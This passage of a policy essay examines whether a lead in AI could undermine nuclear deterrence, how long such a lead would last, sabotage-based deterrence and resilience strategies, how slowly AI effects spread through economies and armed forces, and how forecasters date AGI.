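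A can still gain from an attack that meets only some of these conditions. Shutting down ports and railways for two weeks could affect the outcome of a regional war, especially if the victim has no nuclear weapons or the dispute is too small for either side to risk using them. This advantage is more plausible than complete disarmament and serious enough to justify preparation.

### Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

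Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects that the victim of an attack would have enough weapons left to retaliate. To escape deterrence, a state with a lead in AI would need a successful counterforce strike, which destroys its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes a sceptical essay by the political scientist James Fearon. He argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, because both tasks are very complex and nobody can test them in realistic conditions. He also argues that the defender can respond in many ways, such as by using decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting its computers and keeping several different ways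 of delivering a warhead.

The attacker also has almost no margin for error. Suppose B can deliver 500 warheads and A destroys 99 percent of them, which leaves five. If A's missile defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, there is still a 41 percent chance that at least one gets through. Weisiger thinks no rational government would accept such a risk, because a single nuclear explosion could cause intolerable losses.

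The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leading country could then build hardware on a scale that a country with weaker AI could not match in time.

The argument does not depend on a secret flaw or a perfect plan. In the example above, cheap interceptors might give A three shots at each surviving warhead. If each shot has an independent 90 percent chance of success, A stops all five warheads 99.5 percent of the time. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next two.

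B would also have time to respond, since thousands of interceptors are hard to build in secret. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers several countermeasures, including more nuclear weapons, doomsday weapons, treaties, and attacks on the leader's data centres and chip supply. Some of these would leave both countries less safe. FAI's scenario therefore requires a lead that lasts for years and a rival that cannot find a cheap countermeasure. It is more plausible than a sudden cyber strike that disarms a nuclear power, but it also gives governments more warning.

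Generous and colleagues are less confident than Fearon that existing forces will remain sufficient, mainly because those forces change so slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry US nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take about ten years. If AI sped up a rival's weapons research, new threats could appear faster than the United States could modify its defences. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough defeats them all, but they admit that this could start an arms race.

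They also worry about attacks that the victim cannot trace, since deterrence works only if the attacker expects to be identified. AI could weaken deterrence in this way without locating any submarines.

Even a decisive military advantage might bring less political control than its owner hoped. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite having ample military power there. A country with a nuclear monopoly might still struggle to win everyday international disputes. But a threatened government could not count on its rival's restraint, so this is a better argument against seeking a decisive advantage than against preparing for a rival to gain one.

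### How long would a lead last?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by about four months. That lag equals about five points on Epoch's index, or roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model can complete. In cyber security, the UK's AI Security Institute found that this length doubled in less than five months. If the four-month lag also applies there, open-weight models can complete tasks a little over half as long as the best models can.

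If AI research became ten times as fast, the value of a four-month lead would depend on why the rival is behind. If the rival still needed four months to reproduce each advance, because it had to build its own systems and run its own training, the leader would be ahead by 40 months of progress at today's pace. If the rival could also copy advances ten times as fast, the gap in capability would stay the same and the lead would shrink to about 12 days.

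| Pace of progress | How the rival follows | Lead in calendar time | Lead in progress at today's pace | Lead on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | Takes four months to catch up | 4 months | 4 months | About 5 points |
| Tenfold | Still takes four months to catch up | 4 months | 40 months | 47 to 50 points |
| Tenfold | Copies ten times as fast | 12 days | 4 months | About 5 points |

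A gap of 47 to 50 points is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out three and a half years apart. The rival would be defending itself with something like GPT-4 against a system like Astra. If the rival could not speed up at all, perhaps because it had too few chips to run a large AI workforce, the gap would keep growing. After one year at ten times the normal pace, the leader would have added nine more years of progress to its lead.

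A rival could close the gap much sooner by stealing a model. In his contribution to the RAND and Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage cites RAND experts who found that frontier companies are years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state hackers. A country that stole a finished model would have its abilities immediately, but it would need enough chips to run many copies. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on countries that follow the United States.

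The open-weight lag is also only a rough guide to one state's lead over another. It compares released models, so it misses the systems that companies use internally. A state may also be unable to use its own country's best models. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the US government lacked the computing infrastructure and procurement rules to use the most powerful models for many defence tasks, while China had already linked its AI companies closely to its armed forces. The US military might therefore have no lead even if US companies are four months ahead.

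A four-month lead could be long enough for a cyber attack, because the leader can use new software straight away. It is far too short to build the weapons in FAI's scenario, and even 40 months of AI progress in that time would not speed up physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set. A short lead is most dangerous when the weapon is software and the defender's repairs take years.

### The danger of believing in a decisive lead

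A government might attack a rival's AI programme because it wrongly believes the programme will produce a decisive advantage. So even if Fearon is correct that AGI will not enable a disarming strike, fear of one could still cause a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, shares Mitre's concern about such mistaken beliefs.

A simple calculation shows how little belief this might take. Let p be the chance, in a government's own estimate, that the rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it. Let q be the chance that an attack would prevent this, L the loss if nobody prevents it, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile if

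p × q × L > C

If L is 1,000, C is 50 and q is 0.5, the government only needs to believe that p is above 10 percent. If the attack would lead to nuclear war, C might be as large as L, and no value of p would justify attacking. This makes covert sabotage more tempting than bombing, because the attacker may hope to avoid retaliation.

RAND reports that in one of its Day After AGI exercises, participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the US government's normal procedures. RAND also built a mathematical model of the AI race and found that incentives are likely to keep favouring acceleration, even with the risks of losing control, misuse and war included.

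Game theory helps explain why two countries might make choices that leave both worse off. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The numbers below are illustrative, with A's payoff first in each pair.

| | B cooperates | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

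A does better by sabotaging whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If B sabotages, A gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. The same is true for B, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Root finds that wonder weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse.

Shared dangers might make cooperation possible. Suppose sabotage by either country also creates a risk, such as a loss of control over a hastily built system, that lowers each country's payoff by 1.5. Betraying a cooperative rival now yields only 2.5, which is less than cooperating yields, so neither side wants to break an agreement first. But if A expects B to sabotage, A still does better by sabotaging too (0.5 instead of −0.5). Both cooperation and mutual sabotage can then be stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side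 expects the other to do.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they can count missiles, so they may assume the worst about a rival. She would therefore prefer a faster race in which countries can observe one another's progress. Brundage thinks speed is the danger because it encourages companies to neglect safety. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each had a policy that allowed them to weaken their safeguards if competitors did.

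Both arguments can be correct about part of the risk. If each year of uncertainty brings a 2 percent chance of a serious crisis, the total risk is about 33 percent over 20 years but only 10 percent over five. If racing raises the yearly risk to 10 percent, the five-year total is 41 percent, and the shorter race is more dangerous. Kreps's argument depends on her assumption that governments can see benchmark results and the scale of training. That information can be incomplete, as Anthropic's unreleased models show.

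*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, allows that superintelligence might lead to a wonder weapon, but suggests that people may recognise superintelligence only gradually. Gradual recognition could prevent a panic, but it could also leave each government guessing whether its rival has already reached it.

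### Sabotage as a deterrent

In the 2025 report "Superintelligence Strategy", the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They might secretly spoil a training run or, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. Since every state would expect this response, none would make the attempt. The report also proposes keeping advanced chips away from dangerous groups and staying competitive in AI.

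The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that the nuclear balance depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, while MAIM depends on both being ready to attack first. Mazarr, a RAND researcher, adds several practical objections:

- The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, too many for the other to destroy without nuclear weapons.
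- Intelligence about a rival's AI progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war.
- No clear threshold tells a government when to attack.
- A state might rush to superintelligence before its rivals act, which is the behaviour that the threat is meant to prevent.

The objection that there are too many targets to attack is weaker against covert sabotage, because a training run may depend on one company's software and a few data centres. But such sabotage makes a poor threat. A state that proves it can break into a rival's training system also shows the rival what to repair, and a spoiled run may delay a project by only a few months. The lack of a clear threshold for acting is the more serious problem, since a government that waits until it is certain may be too late, but acting sooner may start a war over a mistake.

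### Resilience and the Rideout strategy

Mazarr prefers to make an attack less attractive. His alternative combines mutual promises not to attack AI programmes, better intelligence about AI progress, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and resilience, which he considers the most important. Resilience includes protected and dispersed data centres, stronger cyber security, disaster recovery, and practice at running essential services when some systems have failed.

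Mueller's essay sorts the ways to prevent an attack into three groups, and each changes a different part of the earlier calculation. Protection lowers q, the chance that an attack succeeds. If dispersing data centres cuts q from 0.5 to 0.1, an attack looks worthwhile only to a government that believes p is above 50 percent, rather than 10 percent. A credible threat of retaliation raises C. Reassurance, such as sharing information or technology, makes leaving the rival alone more attractive. Retaliation is the least reliable of the three against secret sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection therefore has an advantage in these cases, which are also where attacks are most tempting.

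Mueller later developed this approach into AGI Rideout with David Frelinger. In nuclear strategy, a force can ride out an attack if enough of it survives to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient, which would reduce the benefit of attacking US data centres. They also want it to develop ways to counter new military capabilities that rivals gain from AI, which would reduce the benefit of being ahead. Finally, they want to leave future leaders as many options as possible.

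The approach is attractive because much of it would be useful at any speed of AI progress. It also avoids MAIM's hardest question, which is when a rival has come too close to superintelligence. In a separate paper on resilience, RAND argues that a durable advantage depends more on how a country deploys AI models than on how it develops them, and that local governments and companies can also contribute.

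Building resilience can also be dangerous, because a rival may see new military systems as preparation for an attack even if the United States builds them for defence. Resilience also takes time to build, and Mazarr's case against MAIM assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual too, but accepts that a sudden threshold could change this. If progress became ten times as fast, a five-year programme to disperse data centres would be far from complete when the largest gaps appeared.

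Agreements between rivals could reduce the pressure to race, but traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, for instance by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to avoid losing access to valuable markets. A state that believed it was months from a decisive advantage would have much less reason to stay in the cartel.

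## Would the effects arrive as quickly as the capabilities?

Better AI could speed up the design of weapons, but factories would still take years to build. Premise 3 claims that other effects could follow quickly once the capabilities exist. The best-known case against this premise is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

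### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's main point is that better methods, useful applications and widespread adoption arrive at different speeds. They use a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to show the gap between a good test score and a useful product. The tool seemed accurate in the developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

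Adoption takes longest when people have to reorganise their work. Many factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Self-driving cars also took decades to go from demonstrations to paid services, partly because developers had to prove their safety on public roads.

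Changes that need many organisations to agree can stall altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. They don't expect self-improving AI to remove such delays, because the obstacles are outside the AI system.

Supporters of premise 3 reply that no earlier technology could help to install itself. A very capable AI system might learn a firm's habits on the job and work with the firm's existing software. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, sets out both positions and concludes that today's data may not settle the dispute. The reply is persuasive about delays from training users or connecting old software,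 but weaker about delays from licensing, construction or political opposition, where the AI system would have to persuade people or wait for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a stronger claim, that slow adoption will hold back AI progress itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that, on this view, developers need feedback from real use, so each round of progress has to wait until the last one has been widely deployed. It mentions the objection that a superhuman programmer might have general skills that transfer to other fields without much feedback. Progress in 2026 also counts against the claim, at least in programming and mathematics, where models improved quickly by practising on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

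The rest of their view does not depend on AI progress being slow. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $917. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the code or checked whether the agents had copied existing systems. They still counted the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work almost alone for very long periods on some tasks. Refuting the normal-technology view of the economy therefore requires evidence from workplaces rather than benchmark results.

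### Who uses AI, and what they gain

AI has spread quickly as measured by the number of users. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. According to a survey that Margondai and colleagues cite, 39 percent of US adults under 65 had used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly double the personal computer's adoption rate three years after its introduction.

Narayanan notes that about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours. By late 2025, 21 percent of US workers said they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16 percent a year earlier.

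Firms are moving at a similar pace. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of US firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. If the share kept rising by half a point a month, it would reach 50 percent in 2031. But this measure counts a corner shop the same as a national bank, and large firms have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

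McKinsey found no matching change in profits. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent. This could mean that agents are not yet worth their cost, but McKinsey asked only whether there was an effect, so a firm whose gain had grown from 1 to 5 percent would not change the figure.

Another possible explanation is what economists call the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a major technology first spend time and money on training, data and new procedures, so their measured productivity stagnates or falls for some years before it rises. But a technology of little value would produce the same flat results at first.

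People's own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI tools speed up their work. In METR's 2025 study, programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The effect also depends on the task. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which Sarma and colleagues describe, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks the model could handle, but substantially worse work on tasks it could not. Both experiments used models that are now far behind the frontier.

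AI companies' revenue is the best evidence that adoption is faster than these surveys suggest, because customers are unlikely to spend so much on tools they barely use. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times reported over $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

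Revenue measures what customers pay, though, not what they gain. It is also still small compared with the whole economy. The two highest reported figures add up to about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.4 percent of US output, and some of that money comes from other countries. If the total tripled every year, it would exceed 10 percent of today's US output within three years. Few businesses keep growing that fast once they are so large, but the calculation shows why a small share today is weak evidence that the share will still be small in 2029.

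### Young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find similar losses across the workforce.

Other evidence shows little change. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found minimal effects on the Danish labour market up to early 2024. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) concluded that AI had broadly been a normal technology for the economy so far, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. He noted that US unemployment was below 5 percent, economic growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

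These findings are compatible. Workers in their early twenties in exposed jobs make up a small part of the labour force, so their employment can fall without noticeably changing the national unemployment rate. Firms also find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff, so beginners would be the first to feel a wider change. The Danish data end before AI agents became useful for much office work.

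It is less certain that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and software companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back. Employers often reduce junior hiring first in a downturn. The gap is largest in jobs exposed to AI, which suggests AI is a cause, but software is both one of the most exposed fields and one of those that had overhired.

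### How slow steps limit the whole

Software is the clearest example of faster work without equally large results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent and downloads did not rise to match.

A short example shows how this can happen. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days, while the other 20 days of work don't change. The project takes 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times faster, not ten times. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole becomes

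1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. The unchanged part, which used to take a fifth of the time, now takes 71 percent of it. Making the fast part even faster therefore brings little.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Whole project if that work is 10 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | If it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
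| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Increasing the share of the work that AI can do from 80 to 99 percent speeds up the whole job much more than making AI a hundred times faster than people instead of ten. AI research is limited in the same way when some of its steps still need people. The economy could also progress slowly and then speed up suddenly if AI systems learned to do the last few slow tasks.

The software study fits this pattern. If activity is a fair measure of speed, the 180 percent increase in coding activity means coding became 2.8 times as fast. Releases would then rise by 30 percent if coding had been about 36 percent of the work, with testing, design and approval making up the rest. Downloads did not increase, which suggests that people's limited need for new software is a further constraint.

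The formula applies only if the slow steps stay as they are, and people can sometimes drop or redesign them, as the factory owners eventually did. A software firm might let AI systems test one another's code instead of waiting for a human reviewer. Such changes can make the whole process much faster, but somebody has to accept the risk of skipping a check, and in medicine or aviation the rules usually have to change as well.

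### What growth models predict

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ enormously, mostly because of what they assume about slow tasks and about invention.

Daron Acemoglu gave the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over by the average saving on each. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested a saving of 27 percent on labour, which is about 14.4 percent of total costs. The result is

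0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu first estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. He reduced this to about 0.5 percent because the experiments he relied on had covered relatively easy tasks.

This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The experiments used tools from the first years of generative AI, and the 23 percent came from a study of computer vision. Acemoglu also left out new products and scientific discoveries. But his framework still shows what dramatic growth would require. Even if firms automated all of the exposed tasks, his formula would give a gain of only 2.9 percent. For a much larger gain, AI would have to do far more kinds of work, save much more on each, or speed up invention.

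Models of explosive growth assume all of these. In today's economy, the number of workers limits output, because giving a worker a second computer adds little. If machines could do all the work, including research, an economy could keep using its output to build more machines. Suppose a machine produces enough in two years to pay for a copy of itself, and its owners reinvest 60 percent of what it produces. The stock of machines then grows by 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual growth rate of the US economy. If research by the machines halves the cost of making one, growth doubles to 60 percent. Growth keeps accelerating until the machines run short of something they cannot easily make, such as land or ores.

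Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), showed that AI's effect on growth depends on whether essential tasks stay slow. If they do, growth can remain ordinary even as machines take over more of the economy. US farms, for example, became vastly more productive over the twentieth century, and food became so cheap that farming now accounts for only about 1 percent of output. Doubling farm productivity again would hardly affect national growth. AI could likewise make programming or legal research cheap, while people spend their money on things that remain slow to produce, such as care, housing and construction.

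The effects would probably be slower to reach physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks. That rate could rise quickly too, but factories would still have to build the robots.

Growth in the whole economy may be the wrong measure for the security argument. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, never took as much as 1 percent of US output in a year. A government could face a serious new threat while its growth statistics looked normal.

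### Would slow adoption delay attackers?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument about the economy does not apply to deliberate attacks. They write in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case for calm about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society can withstand attacks. Thompson agrees with them about jobs but disagrees about cyber and biological risks, where he expects AI to become dangerous quickly.

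Biology is the more favourable case for governments. Making a biological weapon requires materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing. These requirements also give governments chances to intervene, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing the full set of tasks, which about 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group did, not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual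 tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects. Only about four people in one group and five in the other finished everything, so the result is compatible with AI nearly tripling the chance of success or cutting it by more than three quarters. Because the participants were beginners, the trial also cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill.

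The laboratory trial is even weaker evidence about newer models, which score much higher on Epoch's index. A newer model might be better at spotting a mistake in a photograph of an experiment or at planning around a beginner's weak points. But the main obstacle might still be a lack of practice at the bench, in which case better advice would change little. By October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models.

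### Why armed forces adopt slowly

An army, like a hospital, takes longer to adopt new technology than a lone attacker does. A US military service usually starts planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money. Software has to pass security checks before it can run on classified networks, and weapons need long testing because a fault can kill the people who use them. Commanders then have to train their units and rewrite doctrine, the agreed way of fighting. In peacetime they get little evidence about whether the new methods work.

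History suggests that the last of these steps often decides who benefits. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier at the end of the First World War, but the United States and Japan used it more effectively in the Second. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that an innovation spreads slowly when it is expensive or when armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Sarma and colleagues cite similar work by Jeffrey Ding on whole economies, which supports Mitre's view that adoption matters more than invention.

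By Horowitz's reasoning, the armed forces could adopt an AI assistant for maintenance records fairly quickly, because it is cheap and doesn't change the chain of command. Replacing piloted aircraft with swarms of autonomous ones would take far longer, because it would threaten careers, training schools and existing contracts.

War can shorten these delays. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine was using cheap drones on a mass scale within about two years, and its soldiers and manufacturers sometimes changed designs within weeks. This was possible partly because commercial parts were already available and Ukraine would have lost the war otherwise. A country that has not adapted before a war starts may not have as much time to learn.

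### Why cyber attacks may escape the delay

A cyber unit avoids most of these obstacles because it is small, its weapon is software, and it can switch to a better model without retraining large numbers of troops. A criminal group has no formal procurement process to go through. Both still need computing power and a way into the target, and states may need legal approval for an operation, but none of this has to take years.

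Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can benefit from the same tools as attackers. They point out that for years anyone could download automated programs that found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. This history supports their long-run optimism, though they acknowledge that for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could take down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI.

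However, defence against cyber attacks also depends on adoption. A hospital has to learn about a flaw, test the repair and find a safe time to switch off the affected machines. Its staff may not control the software inside their scanners. The more slowly institutions adopt new tools, the longer attackers with the latest model will face defences built for an older one. So although Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption is reassuring about jobs, it is a reason to worry about cyber security.

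### Fast effects and slow ones

The effects of a capability jump would therefore arrive at very different times. The table gives rough judgements of how long each would take, counted from when a working capability exists.

| Effect | What still has to happen | Main cause of delay | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on poorly defended networks | An attacker gets access to the model | Access controls and computing power | Days to months |
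| Reading copied messages after a practical break in their encryption | Someone runs the attack | Computing power | Days to months |
| Repairing critical systems | Owners find, test and install replacements | Organisation and old equipment | Months to a decade |
| Biological attack by a small group | People obtain materials and learn laboratory skills | Training and physical supplies | Months to years, very uncertain |
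| Armed forces built around AI | Services buy systems, train units and change doctrine | Organisation and law | Years, less in wartime |
| Large numbers of new weapons | Companies test designs and build production lines | Factories | Years |
| Much higher productivity across the economy | Firms redesign work and governments adapt rules | Organisation, law and physical work | Years to decades |

Premise 3 is strongest for the first two rows of the table and weakest for the last. The slower effects still need early attention where the government's response is just as slow, as with warships or power stations. Some delays can also be shorter than the table shows. A group that can hire a contract laboratory does not have to build one, and a country with large drone factories can install better software in drones it has already made.

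## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasts published or still in use in 2026 put the arrival of these capabilities anywhere from 2027 to the next century, partly because they describe different events.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. According to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), its survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) adds that this date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 40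 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted on November 10 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has two well-known questions. The easier one requires a single system to pass a Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to, do well in a school mathematics exam and master an old video game. The harder one requires a longer Turing test, expert knowledge, programming and the ability to assemble a model car.

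In 2023, AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and when machines could fully automate every occupation. The table shows both answers, as reported by Sarma and colleagues, along with a tentative extrapolation by Chan and colleagues and a target OpenAI set for itself.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
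| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Presumably the same | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | A target, not a forecast | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI automates months-long research projects | Trends continue | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Easier AGI question | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder AGI question | None | October 2032 |
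| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI as the institute defines it | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | No major disruption to science | 2116 |

Some forecasts are too vague to include. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a testable claim and judged it unlikely to come true. Infobae reported that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant in autumn 2026.

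### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

The two AI Impacts answers are 69 years apart, which shows how much wording can matter. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time that economic deployment takes, but the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. The surveyed researchers' answers therefore seem inconsistent, which is a reason to distrust their exact dates. Even with the same definition, asking the question differently can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

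On Metaculus, the forecast for the harder definition is only four years later than the 2028 forecast for the easier one. The institute's definition is stricter than either Metaculus definition in most respects, so differences in definition probably explain more than four of the 22 years between 2028 and 2050.

They cannot explain all 22, though. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They expect this about two decades sooner than the other group expects the institute's AGI, even though it requires more skill, albeit with no explicit limit on cost. The two groups disagree about the pace of progress, especially about whether AI will speed up AI research. People who expect a strong feedback loop put all these milestones within months of one another, whereas those who doubt it may put them decades apart.

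The timing of the forecasts may also explain part of the gap. The institute's survey closed on May 11, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines on the AI Futures team, saw only a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest method is to extrapolate the trend, which gets close to the mid-2028 date. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is 5.4 doublings longer. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach that length in late 2027. For an 80 percent success rate, the starting horizon is just under four hours (assuming a constant chance of failure per minute), and the date moves to mid-2028. If the horizon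 doubles every seven months instead, the 80 percent date would be early 2030.

Forecasters can check a method like this on data that was not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each one predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. Even a curve that predicts later results well cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

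It is also unclear what time horizon AI would need to reach for a milestone such as AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's trend is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project has had the same problem forecasting its "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought this required from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds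 up programmers.

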